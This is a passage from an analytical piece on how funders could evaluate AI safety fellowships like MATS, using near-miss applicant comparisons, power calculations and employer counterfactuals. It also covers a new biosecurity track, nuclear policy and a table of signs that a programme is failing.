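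Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares the careers of applicants who scored just above and just below a programme's cutoff. Since scores are noisy, the two groups should have been almost equally promising, so any large difference afterwards is probably due to the programme. She suggests checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which public profiles often show.

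The choice of cutoff matters. In summer 2026, MATS scored applicants for its empirical research track as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

About 600 people reached the next stage, where mentors ranked them, and about 120 received offers. Most people just above the first cutoff therefore never became fellows, so comparing them with those just below would reveal little. Comparing the last person each mentor accepted with the first one they turned down would reveal more.

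Small cohorts also make modest effects hard to detect. If 80% of 60 fellows and 50% of 60 near-misses enter the field, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. That is enough to show that the programme has an effect, but a true difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. With 300 people in each group, the margin falls to about 7 points, though reaching that number would probably require several programmes to pool their data.

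Applicants who narrowly miss a place may also join another fellowship. In a dataset of 647 alumni from nine fellowships, about a fifth had attended more than one. Comparing these applicants with those accepted would then measure how much better one fellowship is than another, which helps a funder choose between them but understates what fellowships achieve together.

One organiser objected that a programme exists mainly for its top few participants, who may achieve more than everyone else combined, whereas this method covers only those at the margin. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither had data on this, but funders can use her method to help decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, a choice they often face.

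Ryan Kidd of MATS said that the programme's main aim was to get talented people into the field faster. He opposed choosing fellows at random because mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest candidates, and because he thought AGI might be only a few years away. These are good reasons not to run a randomised trial, but they don't apply to studying past applicants. He also said that Coefficient Giving had evaluated MATS in detail without publishing the results. Outsiders can't judge those evaluations. Paying an outside firm for an evaluation doesn't guarantee independence. Holton and Yagudin disclose in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that the organisers commissioned their report and that their firm's directors were alumni of the camp.

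To learn whether someone else would have filled a post, researchers would have to ask employers. At the time of hiring, a manager could name the other finalists and say what would have happened if the chosen candidate had not applied. Thomas-Walters found that only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, came close to reporting this. It said that 15 of its headhunting placements involved candidates the employer was not otherwise considering.

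### Biosecurity and nuclear policy

Our biologist can now apply for a similar fellowship in her own field. MATS (2026) added a biosecurity track to its autumn programme, which runs for ten weeks from 28 September. The track covers detecting pathogens, developing medical countermeasures and screening orders for synthetic genetic material. The first fellows have just started, so there are no results yet to compare with those in AI safety.

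The track's fellows get $8,000 a month for computing, which would help a biologist who analyses genetic sequences more than one who needs a high-containment laboratory. Anyone evaluating the track should follow its alumni into health agencies and companies as well as biosecurity organisations.

Nuclear policy probably needs something other than training fellowships. Few nuclear organisations seem to have been hiring since the MacArthur Foundation left the field, so a fellowship would increase the number of applicants but not the number of jobs, unless the funder also paid salaries afterwards. MATS encourages people with a background in nuclear policy to apply to its programme. This may help AI governance but could leave the nuclear field with even fewer young specialists.

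### Signs that a programme is failing

| Sign | What it may mean | What the funder could change |
|---|---|---|
| Near-misses do as well as fellows | The programme selects people who would have succeeded anyway | Look for people who haven't considered the field, or stop funding the programme |
| Many alumni move from one fellowship to another | Employers can't take them on | Pay for supervisors and salaries instead of more places |
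| Employers had several equally good candidates | The programme trains people for roles that are easy to fill | Train people for roles where searches fail |
| Mentors have little time for their fellows | The programme has grown too quickly | Admit fewer fellows or pay for research managers |
| Many alumni take jobs that make AI more powerful | The programme may be adding to the risk | Change how it selects and places people |

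None of these signs is conclusive on its own. About 11% of the alumni in the nine-fellowship dataset did another fellowship afterwards, but some may have needed six months of training instead of three. In the 2024 MATS survey, only 1.4% of respondents worked on making AI more capable, but people doing that work may have been less willing to reply.

A funder can make these signs easier to spot by setting conditions before a cohort begins. The programme could define success in advance, keep every applicant's score and ask applicants to let researchers follow their careers. Results for that cohort would still take at least 18 months, a long time for a funder who expects a deadline in three years. That funder could start with people who applied in 2023 and 2024, provided the programmes obtain their consent or have another legal basis for using their scores.
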